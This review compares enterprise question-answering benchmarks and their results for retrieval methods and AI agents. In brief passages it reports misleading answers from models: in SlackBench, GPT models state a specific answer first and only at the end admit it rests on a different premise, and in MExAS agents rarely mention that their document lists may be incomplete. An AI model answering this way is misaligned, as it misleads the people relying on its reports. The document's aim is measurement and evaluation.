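The HERB experiments make the task easier one step at a time, so the score at each step helps show what goes wrong. The agent uses ReAct, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The agent can search the text of messages, transcripts and documents, and look up employees, customers, pull requests and links.

| What the model gets | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
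|---|---|---|
| Results of one hybrid search (BM25 and dense) | 20.61 | not tested |
| An agent's searches of the whole company | 32.96 | 25.41 |
| An agent's searches of the right product's records | 43.41 | 41.86 |
| All of that product's records, with no search | 38.84 | 76.55 |
| Only the gold evidence | 61.73 | 85.76 |

For Gemini, the main problem was finding evidence. Restricting the search to the right product out of 30 added 16 points to its score. Giving it all of that product's records instead of search results added another 35. Removing everything except the gold evidence then added only nine, so irrelevant records did much less harm than missing ones. Gemini still lost the remaining 14 points to errors it made when given only the gold evidence.

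GPT-4o, by contrast, did worse with all of a product's records than with an agent's search results, and it scored only 61.73 even with the gold evidence. A company that had replaced retrieval with a long input would have gotten much better results with the other model but worse results with GPT-4o.

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4o scored highest as an agent searching the whole company's records but lowest at reading the gold evidence when it was supplied. Reading tests such as LongBench may therefore be a poor way to choose a model that has to run its own searches. However, GPT-4o's lead as an agent depends heavily on customer questions, and without them it is practically tied with DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini.

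### Customer questions and cross-system references

Every method that searched only once scored zero on the customer questions. These methods included plain dense retrieval, hybrid retrieval and four more elaborate methods, three of which organize the corpus as a graph. GPT-4o scored 41.35 with the agent.

This is probably because the answer requires linking records. The team examined how the agent handled 50 questions, eight of them about customers. In all eight, the agent searched the text and then used a tool that converts between a customer's ID and a company name. A message may report a bug from customer CUST-0001, while the name BlueWave appears only in the customer's profile. The profiles and messages were in the same index, but the profile doesn't mention bugs, so a single search may well rank it below the many messages that do.

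Most of the agent's advantage came from the customer questions, which require following an ID from one record to another. Moving from hybrid search to the agent raised GPT-4o's average score by 12.35 points, and these questions account for 10.3 of them. Scores for questions about people and about links and pull requests rose by five or six points each, and the score for content questions fell slightly. For questions that don't require following an ID, the agent was hardly worth its extra cost.

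Cross-system references also change which model looks best. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o on questions about content (36.17 to 32.22) and people (26.62 to 23.45), but scored only 5.87 on questions about customers. A benchmark with only content questions would have ranked DeepSeek-V3 above GPT-4o without revealing that it almost always failed to name the right customer.

Real companies have this problem too. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) studied six enterprises building AI agents to answer questions about their data. The data for a single query was often spread across several database systems that stored the same entity's identifier in different formats. HERB's version is easier because an ID has one form and the agent has a dedicated tool for converting it.

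### Errors with the right evidence, and refusals

Gemini scored zero on 71 of the 815 questions despite having the gold evidence, and DeepSeek-R1 on 108. Choubey and colleagues read 50 of these failures for each model:

| Cause | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning | 32 | 24 |
| Used only part of the evidence | 16 | 11 |
| Gave no answer | 2 | 15 |

Most of the reasoning errors came from questions about a product's previous release. The current team discusses the old release's documents, and the models mistook the people in that discussion for those who had worked on the release. The models often used only part of the evidence in questions that require counting. To find the customer with the most active bugs, a model has to collect every reported bug, remove the fixed ones and add back any that customers have reported again. Both models counted the reopened bugs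 and ignored those that nobody had ever fixed.

GPT-4o's searches were usually too short. In 21 of the 50 cases the team examined, the agent used only text search, and it tended to rely on the first result. Allowing up to 20 attempts per question raised its average score from 32.96 to 37.29, but correct refusals of unanswerable questions fell from 23% to 19%.

Refusal rates varied widely between models. With the same agent and tools, o4-mini recognized 6% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 64%. A system can also have a high refusal rate because it finds nothing. GPT-4o recognized 89% when it had no documents, and GraphRAG, one of the graph methods, reached 63% but averaged only 10.31 on the answerable questions. A refusal rate is therefore useful only alongside the score on answerable questions. Gemini's result is clearly better than GraphRAG's because it averaged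 25.41 on those questions with a similar refusal rate.

### Newer models on HERB's records

These models are all old, and newer results are mixed. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and three GPT-5.6 models on HERB's 238 content questions, using a smaller corpus of 6,365 documents that included all the gold ones. The agent searched the files with ordinary shell commands. In a second condition, it also had a "CorpusMap", a set of pages that each describe one person, product or other entity, list the names it goes by, and link to every document that mentions it.

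| Model | Files only | Files and CorpusMap | Gold documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72.9 |

Of the larger GPT-5.6 models, Terra scored 65.7 with the map and 70.4 with gold documents, while Sol scored 68.0 and 69.1. For these models, finding the evidence for content questions is therefore close to solved, at least in a corpus of this size. The small model Luna scored highest of the four with gold documents but found much less evidence on its own. These scores can't be compared with the 2025 scores because the corpus and the grader are different. They also exclude the question types that depend most on lookups.

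Retrieval is still a serious problem for other questions about the same records. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows*, Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026) derived 1,573 new questions from the histories of HERB's 30 products. They include questions about what is still open on a given date, what has changed, and what a particular employee has missed. In one example, Hannah Garcia promises a piece of work in a chat message and later shares the pull request that completes it. A colleague who saw only the chat message would think the work was still open.

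The experiments used GPT-5.6 Sol and eased the task in steps, as HERB's had. These are F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the questions with structured answers:

| What the model gets | Still open | What changed | What an employee missed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's search results | 21.6 | 57.3 | 22.2 | 31.4 |
| The full project history up to the date | 50.2 | 76.8 | 39.2 | 52.9 |
| Only the gold evidence | 67.2 | 82.7 | 56.2 | 66.9 |
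| Gold evidence and a summary of the project's state | 78.1 | 96.6 | 65.8 | 78.1 |

The agent found only half of the gold evidence. Two systems that store facts or notes in a structured memory did worse, with overall scores of 18.3 and 16.6, mainly because they lost the individual statements that the answers had to name. The model scored only 66.9 even when it was given exactly the right records, so perfect retrieval would still leave a large gap. For instance, it could report both of an employee's promises as completed when the records it was given showed that one was still open.

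Ding and colleagues also checked whether questions are harder when their evidence covers more types of record, such as promises, blockers and customer bugs. When the model worked from search results, the number of types made no difference to scores. When it had the full history or the gold evidence, scores fell somewhat as the number of types rose (correlations between −0.19 and −0.25). This fits the idea that combining different records is difficult in itself, and that failed searches normally hide the difficulty. But the correlations are weak, and one application can hold several of these types, so they provide little evidence about links between applications in particular.

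Part of the difference between the two papers may come from how the agents reached the records. The agent in *Follow the Entities* worked directly on files, while the other paper's agent used HERB's search tools. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of access in another simulated workplace. Agents' success rates were on average 7.85% higher when they read exported Slack files than when they called Slack's search functions, and the cost of using Claude Opus 5.5 fell by more than half.

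SlackBench is smaller than HERB but closer to real work. People and AI coding agents carried out research projects and discussed them in Slack, producing about 3,000 messages with links to 14 code repositories and nine Google Docs. People wrote 35% of the messages and heavily rewrote another 35%. The 140 tasks include 58 searches, which can require several of these sources, and 48 questions that an agent should decline to answer. To get credit for declining, the agent must give the right reason.

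| Model | Searches | Questions to decline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 70.7% | 90.3% | 80.3% |
| Muse Wonder | 81.0% | 62.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT 6 Astra | 62.1% | 54.2% | 60.5% |

Only five of the 33 combinations of model and agent program scored above 66% overall. The system that searched best was not the best at declining to answer, and scores on questions that systems should decline still vary very widely, with the lowest at 1.4%. GPT models often gave a specific answer first and mentioned only at the end that it rested on a different premise, which would mislead an employee who read only the first line. GPT 6 Astra did this on 25% of these questions and Opus 5.5 on 8%.

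### WinSyn: writing the answers before the e-mails

HERB needed experts to design every template and workflow. Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, describe an automatic method from Microsoft Research that starts with a short account of a project, such as a company blog post:

1. A language model invents a company with 20 to 25 employees, their roles and who reports to whom.
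2. It divides the project into five to ten large pieces of work, and each of those into tasks. A graph records which tasks depend on which, and what each one hands over to the next.
3. For every task and working day, it writes a diary entry that lists what each person did, what held them up, who solved the problem and who talked to whom.
4. It writes questions and answers from the diaries. A checking step compares the answers with the diary entries and has unsupported ones corrected or discarded.
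5. It writes the e-mails from the diaries, with the answers fixed. The e-mails can add detail but must not change any answer.
6. It adds distracting e-mails, such as holiday notices, messages about a project with a similar name, and threads in which someone makes a mistake and then corrects it.

The systems under test see only the e-mails. A language model that had to work out answers from the same e-mails would miss the same scattered evidence, and its mistakes would become the reference answers. The model that writes the answers therefore gets a short, structured record of the relevant days from the hidden diaries. For example, a diary entry for July 8 stating that the finance team had raised the meal allowance to $65 would settle the answer before any e-mail mentioned it.

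In one question, an employee asks on July 28 for the current status of work on redefining a set of metrics. An e-mail from July 22 sets out the full plan, one from July 25 reports a first draft of the software that will control the process, and a colleague's reply that day lists rules still missing. A system that finds only the plan will make the project sound much further along than it is, and one that summarizes only the latest message will leave out the plan's safety conditions.

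The method took about 25,000 calls to a language model to produce the four published datasets, which contain only 601 e-mails and 100 questions in total. The computation required grows roughly with the square of the number of employees and tasks, so producing a corpus the size of HERB's would be impractical.

### WinSyn's scores

Sutradhar and colleagues tested two agents, both running on GPT-5.4. One is the ReAct agent from HERB and the other is adapted from Onyx, an open-source search product. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, with scores between 0 and 1 that combine as follows:

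Final score = 0.30 × completeness + 0.30 × soundness + 0.15 × relevance + 0.15 × faithfulness + 0.10 × readability

Completeness is the share of the reference answer's points that the answer covers, and soundness is the share of its statements that are not wrong. Across the four datasets, the ReAct agent's final scores were between 0.71 and 0.79 and Onyx's between 0.69 and 0.71. The results by question type are more informative:

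| Question type | Completeness, ReAct | Completeness, Onyx | Final, ReAct | Final, Onyx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should I work on today? | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Status of the whole project | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Open action items | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Who is responsible for something | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| What was handed over, and to whom | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
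| Catching up on a project | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Preparing for a meeting | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The final score doesn't show how much the answers leave out. Onyx covered 17% of the reference points on project status and still got 0.64, because what it wrote was mostly sound, relevant and readable. A manager who relied on such a report would miss most of the risks and blockers in the reference answer. For questions of this kind, a company should look at completeness alone. It should also ignore small differences between question types, since the 100 questions are divided among 14 types and some have only a few.

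On open action items, responsibilities and handovers, the ReAct agent retrieved every e-mail that the reference answers cite, yet its answers covered between 28% and 47% of the points, so search was not the main obstacle here. Each dataset has fewer than 200 e-mails and the agent could retrieve up to 60 chunks at a time, which made finding the evidence much easier than in HERB. The agent may have failed to select and combine the facts, or some details in the reference answers may appear in the diaries but not in the e-mails. A run with only the gold e-mails would help separate these explanations, but the experiments don't include one.

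Using one model to write the data, answer the questions and grade the answers could also distort the scores, so the team repeated the test with Grok 4.1 Fast as the agent's model and Kimi K2.6 as the judge. The ReAct agent's final scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.67, and its completeness to between 0.14 and 0.28. Because both changed at once, the drop could come from a weaker agent model, a stricter judge or both.

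In this second test, the distracting e-mails reduced the share of cited e-mails that the ReAct agent found on the Stripe dataset from 60% to 33%. The final score fell only from 0.69 to 0.66, which is another reason not to rely on that score.

### Planted facts and changing projects

*DRBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, has broader questions than HERB or WinSyn. Its 100 tasks cover ten fields, including sales, cybersecurity and compliance. In one task, an agent has to work out what a company should change in its product plans to comply with a standard. For each task, the agent writes a report using both public web pages and the company's own files, e-mails and chats. The score depends on how many of the expected insights the report contains, whether its facts are right and how well it is written.

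According to Sutradhar and colleagues, each DRBench task comes with about 20 company files, and the designers planted the needed facts in files that don't conflict with each other. If the policy page and the July e-mail were DRBench files, they would agree about the allowance. An agent that collected every relevant fact could use all of them without checking which were current. In HERB and WinSyn, people revise documents, reverse decisions and reopen bugs, so a statement that was true in March can be false by May. WinSyn's creators have an interest in this contrast, but it follows from how the datasets are built. DRBench is the better test for a company that wants reports drawing on both its own files and the web, and it covers fields that the other two don't.

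### How far the scores can be trusted

HERB's main weakness as a test of general ability is that all 1,514 questions come from 41 templates. The agent's lookup tools for employees, customers, pull requests and links also match the information those templates require. A developer could write a separate search procedure for each template and score well without building a system that handles new questions. Choubey and colleagues warn against this kind of tuning and keep the full workflow descriptions private. A company would learn more from the score of a system whose builders have never worked with HERB.

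GPT-4o wrote HERB's records, graded the answers and was one of the models tested. The possible bias is limited, because GPT-4o directly determines only the content scores, which make up a quarter of the average. For the other question types, it only extracts items for comparison with a fixed list. It also scored lowest when the models were given the gold evidence, which is hard to explain if the benchmark strongly favored it. Human reviewers agreed with its grades on the answers they checked, but all of those answers had scored zero, so the check could not detect grades that were too generous.

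Both benchmarks cover only software and other technical projects. Choubey and colleagues say that other fields, such as healthcare and finance, would need their own experts to design the workflows. WinSyn can start from any written account of a project, but its team has tried it only on technical projects. Neither benchmark's scores have an established link to performance in a real company.

The evidence on cross-system references comes almost entirely from HERB and its successors, because WinSyn's e-mails are all in one system. It is good evidence that a single search fails when the answer depends on an ID whose meaning is in another record. It is weaker evidence of how much difficulty is added when records are spread across applications. HERB has no pairs of questions that differ only in whether the evidence is in one application or several, and its text search treats messages, transcripts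 and documents as a single collection. Many of its references are also explicit. When a product manager in HERB shares a document, the Slack message contains a link to it, whereas the message about Dana's ticket gives only a name and a day.

HERB includes small incidents that span several records. A customer's bug can appear in a Slack discussion, a meeting and a pull request, and some questions require all three. But all these records belong to the product team. The $200 credit also involves an invoice and a customer's e-mail, and HERB has neither kind of record.

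## EnterpriseRAG-Bench: half a million simulated company documents

A large company keeps many times as many records as HERB simulates, and each added document is another that a search can return instead of the right one. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested retrieval on 511,962 simulated documents. Most of the team works at Onyx, which makes the search product that WinSyn's creators adapted for their tests.

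Other researchers have since run the same 500 questions on this corpus at sizes from about a thousand documents to the full half million. A method that led on a thousand documents did badly on half a million, so the size of a test corpus can change which system looks best.

### Writing the documents

The corpus simulates Redwood Inference, a technology company that runs AI models for its customers. The last column gives the share of questions that need evidence from each application, out of the 470 questions with labeled documents.

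| Application | Records | Documents | Questions that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Chat threads | 285,605 | 17% |
| Gmail | E-mails | 121,390 | 11% |
| Linear | Project tickets | 35,308 | 12% |
| Google Drive | Shared files | 25,108 | 13% |
| HubSpot | Customer records | 15,017 | 7% |
| Fireflies | Meeting transcripts | 10,173 | 5% |
| GitHub | Code changes and reviews | 8,052 | 13% |
| Jira | Support tickets | 6,120 | 21% |
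| Confluence | Wiki pages | 5,189 | 24% |

Confluence and Jira hold only 2% of the documents but supply evidence far more often than any other application. The scores may therefore be a poor guide for a company whose answers are mostly in chat.

To keep so many documents consistent, the team and a language model first wrote what the paper calls scaffolding: a company overview, a list of major initiatives, an employee directory, a folder tree for each application, and instructions for what each folder should contain.

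The model then wrote a detailed core, in which each project has about 100 documents. While writing one document, the model could see the plan for all the others and open those it had finished, so a ticket can mention a decision from a meeting that has its own transcript. The core also contains clusters of four to ten documents that the model wrote together, with the facts spread out so that no single document has the full answer.

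Writing the whole corpus this way would have cost too much. For the bulk of it, the team gave the model only the overview, the initiatives, the folder instructions and the file paths of other documents on the same narrow topic. The narrow topics prevent repetition. When the team had a model write 100 documents from the overview alone, an LLM judge found that more than 40% were very similar to another document in the set. Bulk documents have few links to each other and often mention employees who aren't in the directory. The questions that need several related documents draw only on the core, so for those questions the bulk documents only add to the material a system has to search.

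Finally, the team added noise. They moved 5% of the documents to random folders within the same application and another 3% to folders that were plausible but wrong. They also had the model write copies of some documents with certain facts changed, sometimes in a different application. The travel policy page and the July e-mail that raised the meal allowance would be such a pair.

### Questions, scores and label correction

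360 of the 500 questions need only one document. The model wrote each of the 175 "basic" questions from a single document and kept some of its keywords. For the 125 "semantic" questions, it used roundabout phrasing and avoided the document's words where it could. The other categories include questions about a whole project, conflicting documents, and information the corpus doesn't contain.

Each question has a reference answer and a list of facts. GPT-5.4 decides whether an answer agrees with the reference and, separately, what share of the listed facts it contains, which is its completeness. The leaderboard combines the two:

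Score = completeness if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is not

Some lists include negative facts to catch a particular mistake. For the meal allowance, a negative fact could be that the answer must not give $50 as the current amount. An answer of $50 would then score zero, even though it could get a perfect faithfulness score.

In a corpus this large, a question written from one document may have an equally good answer in another. The team therefore ran three retrieval systems on the questions and pooled their results, as TREC does. Three LLM judges sorted each pooled document into "required", "valid" (relevant but unnecessary) or "invalid". A new document becomes required only if a strict majority labels it required, and a gold document stays required unless a majority labels it invalid. If any judge's labels match the original ones, the original labels stand.

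The team discarded questions whose labels had changed and sampled the final 500 from the rest. New systems can still trigger corrections, but these go into later versions so that all leaderboard entries are scored against the same labels. This is better than a fixed pool, which penalized dense retrievers on TREC-COVID. But the rules strongly favor the original labels, and a useful document that none of the three systems found stays unlabeled.

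### How alike the documents are

Company documents may be harder to search than web pages because they resemble each other more. To measure this resemblance, Sun and colleagues turned documents into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each of 1,000 sampled documents, they averaged the similarity to its ten nearest neighbors. They also divided each corpus into ten clusters and compared random pairs of documents.

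| Average similarity | EnterpriseRAG-Bench | Onyx's own files | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten nearest neighbors | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Pairs in the same cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Pairs in different clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The nearest-neighbor figure is the team's main evidence that the simulated corpus is as hard to search as a real one. A high value means many documents are almost as close to a query as the right one, so a small error in the query's vector is enough to retrieve the wrong document.

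Part of the gap with BrowseComp-Plus may come from size, because this figure rises as a corpus grows and BrowseComp-Plus has a fifth as many documents. The similarity of random pairs doesn't rise with corpus size, and it is also much higher in both company corpora. Company documents therefore seem more alike, at least at one software company.

The simulated corpus as a whole matches Onyx's files less closely. Sun and colleagues expected a company's topics to divide more cleanly than the web's. Onyx's files fit that expectation, with pairs in the same cluster 0.20 more similar than pairs in different clusters. The difference is only 0.11 in the simulated corpus, close to the 0.09 in BrowseComp-Plus. The team attributes this to language models being bad at writing the off-topic material found in real archives.

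### BM25 against dense retrieval and a shell-using agent

The team tested three systems, all with GPT-5.4 writing the answers. BM25 and dense retrieval each supplied their top ten documents. The third was an agent that explored the folders with ordinary shell commands, such as `grep`, which finds files containing a given string. It had up to ten minutes per question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

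| Category | Questions | BM25 | Dense | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 175 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Semantic | 125 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Distant parts of one document | 40 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Several documents from a project | 40 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| One document that fits every condition | 30 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Conflicting information | 20 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Every relevant document | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
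| Informal files | 20 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Company-wide overview | 10 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Information not in the corpus | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All | 500 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

BM25 answered 87 more questions correctly than dense retrieval, and 77 of those came from the first three categories, where each question needs only one document. If all ten categories had equal weight, BM25 would still come first, but its lead over dense retrieval would shrink from 17 points to 11.

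The agent gave the most complete answers, with 61.1% of the listed facts against 56.0% for BM25. On questions that need every relevant document, the agent found 59.0% of the gold documents and BM25 found 46.5%, perhaps because the agent could look through files near the ones it had already found. Despite its higher recall, the agent answered one fewer of these 20 questions correctly than BM25.

### Why dense retrieval did so badly

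Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models are trained mostly on public text and handle project codenames, internal acronyms, tickets and chat poorly. This is plausible, and the crowded corpus would make the problem worse, since dense retrieval is already imprecise about specific details.

The way the team made the questions may also have helped BM25. Its lead over dense retrieval is 29 points on basic questions, which keep some keywords, but only 12 on semantic ones, which avoid them, so wording appears to explain only part of the lead. Filtering could also have helped, because discarding questions with a second good document leaves a larger share of questions that depend on an exact detail in a single file, and keyword search is well suited to finding exact details. Nobody has measured this effect. For some categories, a model explored the corpus with `grep` before writing the questions,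 which might favor keyword methods, but all three systems tied on one of those categories, questions with several conditions.

The choice of embedding model is another possible cause. EnterpriseRAG-Bench tested only text-embedding-3-large, from 2024. A later study of the same corpus used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The 8-billion-parameter version of that model scored two and a half times as high as the 0.6B version on BrowseComp-Plus. Neither study tested a leading retriever from 2026 or merged keyword and dense results, as many real systems do.

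Dense retrieval has also done worse than lexical search in other tests. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a test on a single document, BM25 answered 51.0% of the questions correctly and dense retrieval 15.7%. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) found that agents answered questions about past chats more accurately with `grep` than with vector search, but the paper limits its claim to that kind of task. Dense retrieval did better on MuSiQue's Wikipedia passages, where *SAG2* reports a Recall@10 of 77.3% for the dense model NV-Embed-v2 and 54.5% for BM25.

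### The same questions at 28 corpus sizes

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used the benchmark to find out how the size of a corpus affects the choice of method. Their smallest corpus has 1,144 documents:

- all 722 gold documents
- 326 "traps", which concern the same subject as a gold document but have the wrong version, date or decision
- 99 "lures", which resemble an answer to one of the unanswerable questions
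- two overview pages, less five duplicates

From there they added background documents in a fixed order, making each corpus about 1.25 times as large as the last, until the 28th contained all the documents. The questions, the evidence and the most misleading documents stayed the same throughout.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, wrote the answers for every system. BM25 and dense retrieval gave it the top five chunks. The file-searching agent used the same model to list folders, search for strings and open files, with a limit of 80 model calls per question. These are the scores on the benchmark's combined scale at the sizes where the team ran all three:

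| Documents | Tokens in corpus | BM25 | File agent | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 1.7 million | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 2,254 | 3.0 million | 71.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| 6,980 | 8.5 million | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 21,614 | 25.6 million | 64.9 | 62.6 | 44.2 |
| 42,587 | 50.2 million | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 66,932 | 78.6 million | 59.5 | 56.7 | 38.1 |
| 131,876 | 154.7 million | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
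| 511,959 | 600.8 million | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

Wang and colleagues put the crossover at roughly 10 million tokens. The exact point isn't very meaningful, because the two methods score within about three points of each other from 7,000 to 67,000 documents. Even at the smallest size, their margins of error overlap. BM25 has a large advantage only at the full size, where the agent scores 20 points lower than at the previous size tested.

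The agent led on the smallest corpus but used 226,000 tokens per question there, 39 times as many as BM25. Systems that use a language model to extract a graph from the documents were limited by the time needed to build an index. LightRAG's index was only feasible up to 2,254 documents, and the team estimates that building one for the full corpus would take a single server about four years.

### Why the file agent fell behind

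BM25 scores every document against the question. The agent had to guess a string in the right document, and its search tool returned at most 30 file paths, not ranked by relevance. Searching a thousand files for "contract" might return a list short enough to check, but with half a million files, the right one may well not be among the 30.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave the same agent a BM25 search tool in place of its file tools and ran it on 150 of the questions:

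| System | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Found a gold document, full corpus | Tokens per question, full corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 71.6% | 5,800 |
| File agent | 87.1 | 36.9 | 39.0% | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 78.0% | 101,000 |

The agent with BM25 scored highest at both corpus sizes. It had the same model and call limit as the file agent, so the change in search tool accounts for the 32-point gain on the full corpus. When the file agent found a gold document, it scored 85.9, while BM25 scored 73.8 on the questions where it found one. These are different sets of questions, but the scores suggest that the file agent used evidence well and had trouble finding it.

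*SAG2* supports the same conclusion, though it comes from a company testing its own retriever. The retriever starts with BM25, has a small model judge the results, then searches again using terms from the best ones. It scored 62.5 on the full corpus. BM25 scored 50.2 in the same tests, which is close to Wang and colleagues' figure.

### How far the result depends on this agent

The 80-call limit explains only part of the drop. The agent reached it on fewer than 7% of questions at 42,587 documents and on 31% at full size. Even if all of that 31% had scored zero, the other 69% would average only 30.7/0.69 ≈ 44, still below BM25's overall score.

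The tools were also unusually restrictive. The agent could search only for a fixed string and read only the first 8,000 characters of a file. The average wiki page in the corpus has 9,852 characters, and the average meeting transcript has 11,605. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents with full command-line access, which can search for patterns, inspect the text around each match and run small scripts. Such an agent could list only the files that mention both Kessler and Ortiz.

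The program that runs the model also affects the score. On the smallest corpus, the same model scored 86.3 in Wang and colleagues' program but 43.9 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That difference is far larger than the gap between BM25 and the file agent at any corpus size.

Sun and colleagues gave their agent real shell commands and a stronger model, GPT-5.4, than the scaling study used. On the full corpus, the agent trailed BM25 by 8 points in correctness but beat it in completeness. The 8-point gap and the scaling study's 20-point gap aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a better agent trails by much less.

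Newer agents still miss more documents as the corpus grows. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) asked agents to find every document that meets a condition, such as every medical paper reporting a kidney injury from a drug. The full corpora have between 4,676 and 290,956 documents. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both running in Codex, average recall fell from at least 80% on a tenth of each corpus to 48% and 53% on the full corpora. The agents relied on text patterns and rarely mentioned that their lists might be incomplete.

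Claude Opus 5.5 avoided much of this loss by dividing the reading among many smaller agents. On half-size corpora, it found 81.9% of the documents, compared with 62.8% and 69.6% for the GPT agents, but it used 2.56 times as many tokens as the corpus contained. At that rate, one question about all of EnterpriseRAG-Bench would take about 1.5 billion tokens, so even with a frontier model, reducing the loss takes a lot of computation. Finding every document is harder than answering most questions, so these figures aren't enough to tell where a current agent would fall behind BM25.

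BM25 might also need a much larger corpus to catch up with the file agent when questions share fewer words with the files. At the smallest corpus size, the file agent led BM25 by 9.4 points on paraphrased questions, compared with 2.7 points on the full set with the original wording. Wang and colleagues tested paraphrased questions only on corpora of 1,144 and 2,254 documents.

### What a small corpus can still test

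Many company-style benchmarks are smaller than the smallest corpus in the scaling study. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026) has 160 documents, and WinSyn and DRBench are similarly small. A company that compared BM25 with a file agent on a benchmark this small might well choose the agent, then find that it fails on the full archive.

The same qualification applies to the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol could locate nearly all the evidence for HERB's content questions. That test used 6,365 documents, about the size at which BM25 and the file agent tied here.

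Tests on small corpora are more reliable for other comparisons. BM25 beat dense retrieval by 16 to 21 points at every corpus size, so a thousand documents would have been enough to choose between them. A small corpus can also show whether a model, given the relevant documents, recognizes an outdated policy or combines several records correctly, because adding background documents doesn't change that task.

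A company that can't label questions for its whole archive can copy Wang and colleagues' design. The design needs a few dozen questions with known evidence, some documents that are easy to confuse with that evidence, and a growing number of unlabeled files as background. If a system's score falls steeply as the background grows, its score on the small corpus is a poor guide to how it will perform on the whole archive. Some of the added files may also contain good answers, so the company should check a sample of the apparent failures by hand.

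### References, changes and missing answers

Answering a question about a project takes evidence from nearly three applications on average, so the benchmark tests whether a system can gather evidence across applications. It doesn't deliberately test whether a system can follow a reference from one application to another. Sun and colleagues leave sequential questions, such as the one about the cleaning contract, for future work. BM25's strong result here may not carry over to sequential questions, since single searches failed on HERB's customer questions.

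Only 20 questions concern conflicting information. In 18 of them, the two documents are in different applications, a realistic arrangement that few other benchmarks have. But with so few questions, BM25's lead over the agent, 90% to 80%, comes from just two answers. The model also had both documents when it wrote each question, so the wording may hint at a conflict, whereas an employee who asks about the meal allowance usually doesn't know that it has changed.

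*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* also lists questions that ask for the latest document on a subject as future work. HoH, FRESCO and VersionQA are built around replaced facts, and *CorporateBench* generates company documents from a set of facts that changes over time.

Some project questions require tracing a cause through several documents, which is close to explaining an incident. But none of the 40 project questions uses evidence from customer records, and the corpus has no billing system. A question like the one about the $200 credit would need both customer and billing records.

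All three baselines answered all 20 unanswerable questions correctly, so these questions don't distinguish between the systems. Refusal rates varied widely on HERB, so a perfect score here is weak evidence that a system will decline when it should. Wang and colleagues found that their file agent, with its smaller model, sometimes gave unsupported answers to these questions.

The documents are also tidier than real ones. Sun and colleagues point out that the chat threads are too long and lack the tangents and misunderstandings of real conversations. The threads therefore omit irrelevant text that would be easy to discard, but also realistic noise that could mislead a system.

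### Onyx's leaderboard

Onyx's own product ranks first on the company's *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* leaderboard with a score of 72.4, ahead of OpenClaw (68.2), OpenAI File Search (61.0) and RAGFlow (50.2). The lowest score is 24.9. Onyx ran the comparison and checks new submissions itself, and on the same page it invites readers to try its product on their own data. Its product also beat ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Enterprise and Notion AI in an earlier 99-question test by Onyx, *Benchmarking agentic RAG on workplace questions*.

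Onyx has published the documents, questions and grading code, so others can check the results. Wang and colleagues' BM25 system scored 50.5 on the same scale with only five chunks and a 27-billion-parameter model. That would put it fourth on the leaderboard, ahead of Amazon Q and Azure AI Search, if the two setups were otherwise equivalent. Either several commercial products are worse than a basic keyword search on this corpus, or Onyx ran those products with unsuitable settings.

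Onyx did less well in outside tests by WinSyn, where a plain ReAct agent usually gave more complete answers than an adapted version of Onyx. Onyx's first place is a reason for a company to include it in a trial, but the company should run that trial itself.

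## HoH, FRESCO and VersionQA: facts that change over time

Suppose a shop's returns policy says customers have 30 days to return a product, and a later version changes only the number, to 60. An employee asks, "How long do customers have to return a product?" The question contains neither number, so BM25 gives both versions the same score. An embedding model turns them into almost the same vector, and the small difference doesn't indicate which policy is in force. A stronger embedding model would find both versions more reliably, but it would be no more likely to rank the current one first.

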